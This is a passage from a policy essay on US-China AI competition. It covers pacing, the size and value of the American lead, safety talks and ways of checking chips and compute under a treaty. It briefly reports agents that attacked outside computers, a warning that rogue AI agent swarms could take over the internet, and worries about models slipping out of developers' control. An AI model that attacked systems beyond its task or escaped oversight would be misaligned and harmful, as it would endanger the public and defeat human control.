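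This assumes that Chinese companies would progress just as fast with fewer new American models to learn from. If a share c of Chinese progress instead depends on American progress and slows with it, China's pace is (1 − c) + cs, where s is the American pace as a fraction of normal. Subtracting s leaves (1 − s)(1 − c), so a slowdown lasting time T shrinks the lead by (1 − s)(1 − c)T. If c is 0.5, a year at half pace shrinks the lead by three months instead of six.

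The table shows what would remain after that year, for three of the leads that people have measured.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress (c) | Months of lead lost | Left from 8 months | Left from 6 months | Left from 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | China ahead |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | China ahead |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

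The value of c matters about as much as the size of the lead, especially to supporters of pacing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" to make AI systems safer. He also warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. If the United States slowed down alone with an eight-month lead, it could delay by one year without falling behind only if c were at least one third, and by two years only if c were at least two thirds.

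Nobody has measured c. The newsletter essay *America First* calls for measuring almost exactly the same quantity, the share of each foreign release that depends on what American companies have already made public. The essay suggests that if this share is high, slowing down American companies alone might work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much faster.

Some of the evidence points to a high value. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, mainly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic also believes Chinese companies have kept up partly by distilling American models. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies have made it harder to copy the reasoning behind their models' answers, and that DeepSeek is now struggling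 with this.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, which may be another sign of copying. American companies block most hacking requests in the public versions of their models, so a company that relied on copying those models would have fewer examples of hacking to learn from. But there are other explanations, including that Moonshot AI cared more about ordinary programming.

Several leading Chinese companies deny that they depend on distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence credits their progress to growing expertise and to engineers who get more out of Chinese chips. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model, according to NDTV. The House committee and Anthropic both want tougher measures against distillation, so they have reason to stress how much it helps China. Values of 0.5 and 0.2 are both plausible.

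Even if its average were known, c would probably change during a slowdown. A company eight months behind can keep learning from American models already available, so it might at first hardly notice that new ones were arriving more slowly. As it got closer, it would have less left to copy. China might therefore close much of the gap quickly and then find it hard to overtake American companies. This would not reassure people who value a long lead, but it would matter to those who mainly fear a Chinese model that no American company can match.

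80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, and chips are a large part of that help. But a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips can keep using them while OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, and it might even find more to rent. Taking the chips away slows China down directly. If export controls cut China's pace to three quarters of normal while American companies worked at half pace, the United States would lose three months of lead in a year, the same loss as with c at 0.5 and no new controls.

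The November limits on rented computing power are an early test of how much controls can do. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A few late models would not prove much, but the case for controls will be much stronger if Chinese companies fall steadily further behind over the next year.

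China could also speed up while the United States slowed down, which would make the loss larger. Americans often point to its engineers, electricity and data. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of these would make much difference during a slowdown. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into compute. And companies in both countries start by training their models on much the same internet text.

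Qian's point about chips is the most convincing, since a chip shortage would limit what extra engineers could achieve. It probably holds for a slowdown of six months or a year, but it would be weaker if a longer one gave Huawei time to catch up with Nvidia.

The effect on the American lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. *America First* points out that companies could release new capabilities later without developing them much more slowly. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, and the lead might even grow. Later release would help against criminals who misuse public models, but it would do little to stop a company from losing control of a model before release, which is one of the risks that Amodei wants time to address.

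### What the lead is worth

Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China got ahead implies that the United States could not bear to lose its lead. Anthropic's *2028* goes into more detail, imagining two versions of that year. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the newest of them until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, and American products dominate the world market.

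In the worse version, American companies are still a few months ahead, roughly the lead they have today, but it is not enough. The Chinese government has spread slightly weaker AI quickly through its economy and armed forces, hackers working for the Chinese military have broken into important systems in most countries, and cheap Chinese models are winning customers around the world. Anthropic's introduction also mentions China "even overtaking America", but its detailed scenario does not depend on this.

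This weakens the idea that the lead itself decides who wins. If China can gain so much from models slightly worse than America's, how widely a country uses AI may matter as much as how good its best model is. Anthropic calls model intelligence the most important front of the competition, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

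Computer security is the clearest example of how a lead turns into power. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a company in China had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack computers whose owners did not yet know about the flaws.

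In this example, the lead gives defenders time to make repairs. How much they need depends on how quickly they can update their systems. Two months might be plenty for a browser, which updates itself, but far too little for the old computers in a hospital or power station. Investing in faster repairs would make a short lead safer. It would also benefit the United States if China stole a model or built one sooner than expected.

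Another reason to want a long lead, according to Anthropic, is that a close race between two countries pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, so Chinese companies might well be less careful if they led. But a lead doesn't by itself make American companies careful. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July, when American models were about half a year ahead, and American companies will keep competing with one another however far behind China is.

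Advocates of a large lead have been asked before how a lead becomes national power. Jordan Schneider asked Amodei in an interview for ChinaTalk after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

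Unless advocates of protecting the lead say how long it needs to be, they can use it to justify putting off restraint forever. If eight months is too short, someone can always say the same of sixteen. Anthropic gives a range of 12 to 24 months, but that is the lead it thinks policy could achieve, not the lead at which American companies could safely slow down. The case for the lead would be stronger if its advocates said what they would do with a longer lead that they cannot do now.

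The companies also make money from the lead. Anthropic sells frontier models, and the policies it recommends would weaken Chinese rivals and promote American AI abroad. One rival model, V4 Pro, cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks in CAISI's tests. Chip companies have the opposite interest. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Intel, Qualcomm and two other American chip companies earned more from China than from the United States, and that the industry's trade association warned that controls could harm American firms. Either side may still be right, but it makes sense to be more sceptical of their claims about what a Chinese lead in 2028 would do than of benchmark scores, because nobody can test those claims yet.

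### What Beijing is trying to win

If the Chinese government were trying to build a decisive superintelligence before anyone else, a Chinese lead would be more worrying, and China would be more likely to press on while the United States held back.

Much of the evidence suggests that Beijing puts more emphasis on deployment. Its AI+ Initiative promotes AI use throughout the economy and government, and Anthropic notes that it also prioritizes "embodied intelligence", which includes robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete in ways other than building the most capable model, partly because of limited resources and partly because of government policy. This fits the view, mentioned earlier, that only Washington appears to be promoting a race to superintelligence.

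But a shortage of chips may explain some of this. If Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, useful models because they lack the chips to train larger ones, they might change course once they had enough. Anthropic regards China as the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to build the most advanced models, and says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could catch up during an American slowdown even if no Chinese official ordered them to.

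China's recent draft export rules suggest that officials value advanced models more than they used to. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 items, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled technologies, and required companies to register such exports immediately. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China has recently used the list to gain leverage over countries that depend on its technology. The rules may slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which the House Homeland Security Committee regards as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China. They show that Beijing wants control over what its companies have built, but not that it is racing to build superintelligence.

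On the whole, the Chinese government seems to put deploying AI ahead of reaching the frontier, though some Chinese companies are trying to reach it. This offers some reassurance to Americans who fear that China would suddenly win everything, but not to those who fear that it would take over markets or strengthen its police, because wide deployment is what worries them.

### Pressure, pacing or a trade

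McGuire wants Washington to widen its lead before it seeks a serious agreement. He argues that China will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up, so the United States should apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in its export controls. He believes this could increase the lead to 18 or 24 months, and that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it. China would comply with an agreement, in his view, because the United States could use its better models to detect and punish cheating. Meanwhile, he would allow a narrow dialogue about safety but keep export controls off the agenda.

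The obvious problem with maximum pressure is how long it would take. The American lead grows by a month each month only if China stops completely. If controls halved China's pace while American companies carried on as before, an eight-month lead would take 20 months to grow to 18 months, and 32 months to grow to 24. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, maximum pressure would produce an agreement too late to address the dangers that make one urgent.

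McGuire could reply that an early agreement would be worthless because China would not keep it. He thinks it would be a reckless gamble to wait for a disaster to change Chinese minds, as the Cuban Missile Crisis changed American and Soviet ones. But his own plan would require American companies to keep advancing at full speed for a year or two, and people who think the main danger is losing control of AI will see that as a gamble too.

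Amodei would slow down sooner. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

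Amodei's proposals are compatible if controls slow China about as much as pacing slows the United States. If both countries worked at half pace, the lead would stay the same, even without Chinese consent. But the controls would have to work very well. If the United States worked at half pace and China at three quarters, an eight-month lead would last 32 months, which may be long enough for the safety work he has in mind. If China kept its full pace, the lead would last 16 months.

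In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say Washington should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back Chinese AI, and use the threat to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

McGuire would use much the same tools but take the opposite approach to bargaining. If export controls are not open to negotiation, China cannot get them lifted by signing an agreement, so they can weaken China but give it no direct reason to sign. A threat works better if the other side can avoid it by cooperating. For the same reason, Amodei's promise to stand firm makes China's consent harder to win. Salib and Goldstein offer Beijing a clearer reason to agree, but American officials whose whole aim is to keep China in second place will not accept a deal that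 gives it a way out of that position.

### Whether a wider lead would bring China to an agreement

The best argument for McGuire's view is that a country far behind has more to fear from its rival. Anthropic agrees that safety talks go best when the United States has a large advantage. A commentary in Townhall (2026) blamed the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting on a lack of American leverage. But it said in May that the United States already had enough, and recommended that the two presidents acknowledge the shared risk in a single sentence and each appoint an official to work on it, without waiting for a larger lead.

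Pressure doesn't prevent all cooperation, since Trump and Xi reached their loose understanding about military AI just after Washington announced its limits on rented chips. But China gave up almost nothing in that understanding. A limit on its most advanced models would be a much bigger concession, and Beijing has not yet accepted one, under pressure or otherwise.

Pressure can also lead a country to depend less on its rival. China Focus argues that China answered American trade pressure with pressure of its own, since it controls about 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, and that supply chains adapted to the tariffs. Something similar may be happening with chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If the move succeeds, export controls will be a weaker threat in a few years.

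In the Leuven model, a wider lead makes the side that is behind harder to persuade, which is another reason for doubt. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. China would have such an interest only if it feared uncontrolled AI from any source, and not only American power.

A wider American lead probably makes Beijing keener to limit American AI but less willing to accept terms that would keep China behind. If Washington asked only for common tests before release or limits on self-improving AI, China might agree even while far behind, particularly in return for some relief from export controls. But however much the Chinese government feared AI, it would have good reason to refuse a deal that made the present gap permanent.

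## The fear that China would use the talks to obtain technology

China could gain from safety talks even if they never led to an agreement. McGuire believes the Chinese government sees such talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. This fear does not follow party lines either. When Semafor asked senators about the planned AI dialogue after the Beijing summit, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal thought it likely to "involve intellectual property theft". Andy Kim, another Democrat, wanted more detail but was not opposed, and the Republican James Lankford supported the talks.

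The talks could help China in three ways. Chinese experts might pick up technical secrets while discussing safety. Chinese negotiators might offer promises about safety in return for looser export controls. Or China might just keep talking, giving its companies time to catch up while Washington puts off tougher measures to keep the talks cordial. The main evidence for this is a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

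### The Geneva meeting

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, that government experts from the two countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Before the Geneva talks, an American official told reporters that the two sides would exchange views on technical risks and that he expected no major deals, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. American officials also ruled out technical collaboration, as *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* notes.

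The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led an American team from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists officials from China's science ministry, industry ministry, state planning agency and internet regulator, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Yang's department posted the same list on the social network WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the post.

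Both sides explained how they deal with AI risks. The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", though PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that their spokeswoman didn't elaborate. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to lead global AI governance and, by their own account, took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but they announced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

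American participants were disappointed. In McGuire's account, the United States sent leading technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, and China sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports similar private complaints that the delegation was full of diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously discuss frontier AI. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

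*China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited observers who thought China had behaved responsibly and who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for hindering cooperation.

### What the choice of delegates shows

McGuire's description of the Chinese delegation is incomplete, since four of the six bodies in it do not specialise in foreign affairs. Those four may still have sent generalists, and neither government published a full list of names. If diplomats did dominate, as he says, Beijing was less likely to be after technical secrets, because a government that wanted to learn how American laboratories test their models would have sent people who could understand the answers. The complaints about chips fit the second route better, although neither government's account mentions an offer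 to trade safety measures for chips.

The Chinese government's behavior doesn't by itself show that it doesn't care about safety. A government that did care might have behaved in much the same way, for several reasons.

One explanation is bureaucratic. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, so it was a natural choice to run a first government meeting on any subject, and it had an interest in controlling what other agencies told the Americans. When the two countries resumed talks through their trade officials in 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng took over for China. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads for the United States, and few Americans would take the choice of a finance official as proof that their government doesn't care about safety.

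China also has a real grievance. McGuire himself writes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. It would have been odd for Chinese officials not to mention the controls at a meeting with the Commerce Department, which runs them. The Americans also raised complaints at the meeting.

Caution could explain the rest of China's behavior. Since the Americans had already ruled out technical collaboration, China had little reason to bring engineers to a first meeting. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions, and to look like a responsible power. The wish for insight is close to what McGuire fears, but a government can want to know what its rival is thinking and also want to prevent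 accidents.

The two sides may also have meant different things by safety. The Geopolitechs essay, whose author has taken part in Track II exchanges, reports that Chinese participants mostly discuss existing problems, such as chip restrictions, illegal content and the registration of models, while Americans prefer to discuss catastrophes and loss of control. This difference may explain some of what the Americans in Geneva took for evasion.

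One meeting is weak evidence of whether Beijing takes frontier risks seriously, as a rough calculation shows. An American might start out thinking that concern and indifference are equally likely. He might estimate that an indifferent government would have behaved as China did in Geneva 90 per cent of the time, and a concerned one 60 per cent of the time. After the meeting, he should put the chance of indifference at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of indifference, he would have to believe that a concerned government would have behaved that way only 10 per cent of the time.

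Later events are weak evidence that China was not indifferent. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the 2024 Geneva dialogue with the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons in November of that year. McGuire calls that agreement sensible but doubts that China would accept harder ones.

### What a safety exchange could give away

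Even if the Chinese delegates care about safety, they could learn things that help Chinese companies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem by research area and considers four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information, or let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table gives the paper's ratings.

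| Area of cooperation | More capable AI everywhere | Rival gains more | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

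Protocols are the safest form of cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better model. Research on verification is nearly as safe if it is limited to checking specific claims, such as how much compute a company used, although inspections raise problems of their own. Shared infrastructure is riskier, since a computing cluster for safety research can also be used to train other models.

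Evaluations reveal more than one might expect, because testers have to find out the most a model can do, a process experts call elicitation. Researchers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A Chinese tester who learned a new trick of this kind could take it straight to a Chinese company. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress towards it. And a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain the knowledge of weapons experts.

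Other evaluations carry much less risk. Experts could compare ways of measuring bias, or of checking whether a model's training data included the test questions, without discussing weapons.

These ratings are informed judgements, and some of the researchers behind them work for organisations that promote international cooperation on AI safety. The researchers also wrote before Anthropic built Mythos. Hacking tests are probably more sensitive now that the best models can combine software flaws into working attacks. Still, Bucknall and colleagues do not rate any of the risks above moderate.

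On this scale, the incident channel agreed in September is close to the safest form of cooperation. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, according to The Straits Times, is harder to place. Officials are discussing protocols if they explain how they decide that a model needs more testing before release, but they are sharing elicitation techniques if they explain which instructions and software tools made a model break into a network. A promise to discuss "testing" covers both, so the American delegation needs to agree on the distinction before it leaves.

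In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. He thinks the exchange should lean heavily towards such techniques, and that if the details are too risky to share, the experts can discuss their general approach instead.

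McGuire's own figures suggest that a 2 per cent gain for China would be a small concession. If AI capabilities double every four months, as he says, a model becomes 2 per cent more capable in about three and a half days. Ten techniques that each gave this gain would advance China by about five weeks. That is more noticeable against a lead of eight months, but in return Chinese models would be considerably safer.

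The effects of real techniques are harder to measure. Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models behave better, but it also made them more useful. A model that reliably follows instructions might also be more useful to an army. So it matters which capability improves, since the Pentagon might worry about a 2 per cent gain in hacking but would not worry about the same gain in writing business letters.

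In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI safeguard that works on any model, such as a procedure for shutting down a misbehaving agent, might be just as safe to share, but sharing one that only makes sense to someone who knows how Anthropic trains its models would mean revealing sensitive information.

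Some Chinese experts have the reverse worry, that Americans would use joint tests to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies, according to Geopolitechs. These experts would probably refuse to let outsiders examine the inside of a model. Yet Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both want the two countries to exchange evaluation methods. American experts have proposed much the same exchanges, though a suspicious American might object that evaluation methods are among the more revealing topics. Chinese and American researchers already publish more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, including papers on AI safety.

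### Copied models, smuggled chips and Mythos

The strongest evidence that China wants American technology comes from outside the talks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accuse Chinese rivals of systematic distillation, according to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian report. Several of those rivals deny relying on it. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning developers who steal intellectual property. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to respond with "all necessary measures".

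American authorities also accuse a Singaporean company of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November after admitting an affair with a former employee whom American officials suspect of spying for China. She is under investigation, and the allegations remain unproven. Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed International, which has ties to the same woman. He planned to raise the matter in Shenzhen, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said Huang did not come up in his conversation with the Chinese.

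In April 2026, at a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic staff to give Beijing access to the company's Mythos model. Anthropic refused. It had already given the model to the US government and more than 40 organisations. The request was unofficial, but La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that it alarmed the National Security Council. Some officials took it as a sign that Beijing would use every possible route to get the model.

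They may be right, but the request was open and Anthropic could say no. China also had a defensive reason to ask. Chinese officials fear that someone could use Mythos to attack their country, and by August they were asking why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. Americans also shut out other countries. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two newer Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, and it lifted the ban less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries.

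If the accusations are true, distillation and smuggling show that some Chinese companies and agents are willing to break American rules. They are much weaker evidence of what China could obtain at a safety meeting, because distillation requires access to a model and smuggling requires middlemen, and a safety dialogue provides neither. China would still have these opportunities if the United States cancelled the talks.

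The Nvidia case does support a narrower worry, which is that talks introduce people to each other, and someone who wants secrets may gain more from a friendship with the right person than from any document. Governments can warn their negotiators about this and keep records of who meets whom. Company engineers at unofficial (Track II) meetings may have less protection, even though they know more about frontier models than most diplomats do. Track II organisers should probably take this risk more seriously than official delegations need to.

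### Safety promises in return for chips

McGuire and Sheehan disagree about how much a dialogue can achieve, but both want to keep export controls out of it. McGuire wants to preserve the American lead, and looser controls would defeat his plan for "maximum pressure". Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort from people who want to solve the problem, and that China would not make that effort for the sake of a concession. If Chinese officials are only interested in bargaining over chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

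An agreement that let the United States check that Chinese developers were running serious tests could answer Sheehan's objection, because the developers' motives would then matter less. It would not satisfy McGuire, because the chips would help China catch up even if China kept its word.

Once China has the chips, the United States cannot easily get them back, but China can stop testing its models at any time. Rented computing power would be a safer concession, since American officials could end access if China broke its promises, but the Commerce Department restricted remote access in November.

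Sheehan and McGuire want to keep the dialogue separate from the argument over chips, but many people on the Chinese side do not think the two can be separated. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington tightens its chip controls. Some think the United States asks for negotiations when its lead is small and uses pressure when its lead is large. Cai accepts limits on what the dialogue should cover, but warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on cloud services, open-source models or scientific exchange.

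In practice, the two governments have not kept AI far apart from other issues. They discussed it in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, judged it impossible to separate AI completely from the rest of the relationship.

So far, though, the United States does not appear to have traded any chips for safety promises. It tightened its export controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. China may buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, with a licence, but The Straits Times reports that Bessent described a "paucity" of orders as China tries to build its own chips. The H200 is therefore less useful in bargaining than many Americans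 assume, although China may still want the better chips that it cannot legally buy.

### Talking while China catches up

Talks alone do not slow American companies down. American companies kept building better models during the two years between the Geneva meeting and the decision to start a new dialogue. China need not have caused that gap, because the Trump administration was unenthusiastic about the idea for most of its first year. Delay helps China only if the United States holds something back to keep the talks going.

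There is some evidence that Trump's courtship of Xi delayed action against China's pursuit of American chips. Bessent pushed for such action for months, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the courtship and advisers who were sceptical of economic warfare slowed him down. Chinese companies therefore had months to reach American chips "through the back door". If the new rule slows Chinese companies to three quarters of their normal pace, each month of delay shortened the United States' lead by about a week.

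Trump was also protecting a truce over tariffs and rare earths, and a boom in technology shares, so the AI dialogue was not solely to blame for this. China held back too, preparing possible sanctions on American AI companies but not using them before Xi's visit. But the episode shows that the wish to keep good relations can lead to real concessions even when no agreement requires them.

Washington could avoid that problem by deciding on export controls without regard to the dates of meetings. The November rule is an encouraging example, because China could have canceled the Shenzhen summit in protest, but Xi still met Trump.

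## The fear that Chinese compliance could not be verified

Many Americans doubt that they could find out whether China was keeping its promises under an AI safety agreement. McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, writes that any agreement with China on AI safety would be "impossible to verify". David Sacks told Fox News in September that AI differs from the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports the interview.

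The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that verification might fail because AI has no equivalent to the ship tonnage that naval treaties could limit. Counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reveals little about what the model can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. R Street therefore supports talks and hotlines but opposes binding limits.

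McGuire's claim is hard to reconcile with his own plan, which relies on superior American models to catch Chinese cheating. If better models can do that, verification is difficult but possible. R Street is more consistent, but it treats AI development as a single thing that inspectors either can or can't see, when some parts are much easier to see than others.

### What there is to check

A hotline for AI incidents needs almost no checking. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a report. The victims would often notice such a break-in, so Americans would sometimes learn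 without inspections that China had failed to report one.

The United States doesn't yet have all the rules it would need at home either. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, a bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

A cap on large training runs requires much more, but those runs leave physical traces. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building. Governments can look for all of these.

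The hardest promise to check would be a limit on AI systems that do AI research. Amodei wants a speed limit on this kind of self-improvement and compares it to SALT, the American-Soviet agreements that capped missiles. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way a satellite can count missiles. He writes that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. Some Chinese companies are already working towards such systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

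Evidence about AI-driven research would have to come from inside the laboratory. Inspectors might read logs of what the AI agents worked on, or ask employees how many experiments a human had designed. A company that wanted to hide this research could falsify the logs, and no unusual building or power line would reveal it.

According to the same blog post, Trump said the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen that the two had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Nobody can judge whether those guardrails are verifiable until the two governments describe them.

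### A draft agreement with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and that could last for decades. They accept that neither country has the political will to sign it. The treaty is much stricter than anything the two governments have discussed, but it sets out exactly what inspectors would have to count.

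The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Its unit for chips is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval on site from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
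| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips together or linking them | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computing instead. In effect, they propose computing as the missing equivalent of tonnage, though an imperfect one, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

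Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Each country would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips to declared sites, and would then update its register at least every 90 days. Once the chips were in place, inspectors would need to know what they were being used for, whether new chips were arriving at the same sites, and whether anyone had hidden others elsewhere.

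### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to a data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory argue that this would be enough to control new chips today, since nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

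China's own chip industry is the weak point in verification. Nvidia could tell American officials how many chips it had sold, but only inspectors in Chinese factories could confirm how many Huawei had made. Huawei's output is still small, but export controls encourage Chinese companies to buy from it. McGuire's maximum pressure would slow China down now but could make its chips harder to count later.

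Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimates, which put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The data centres it has located hold only 15 per cent of the world total, but it looked only for large ones and used public sources. Governments could also demand sales records and question the technicians who install the equipment.

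An inventory of 1.1 million Chinese chips would have to be accurate to within 1 per cent to rule out a secret site with 10,000 of them. To rule out a site with 100, it could miss no more than about one chip in 11,000. Smuggling makes this accuracy harder to reach, because a Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips would be admitting that it had obtained them illegally. An agreement would probably have to promise such companies amnesty.

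### Inside a declared data centre

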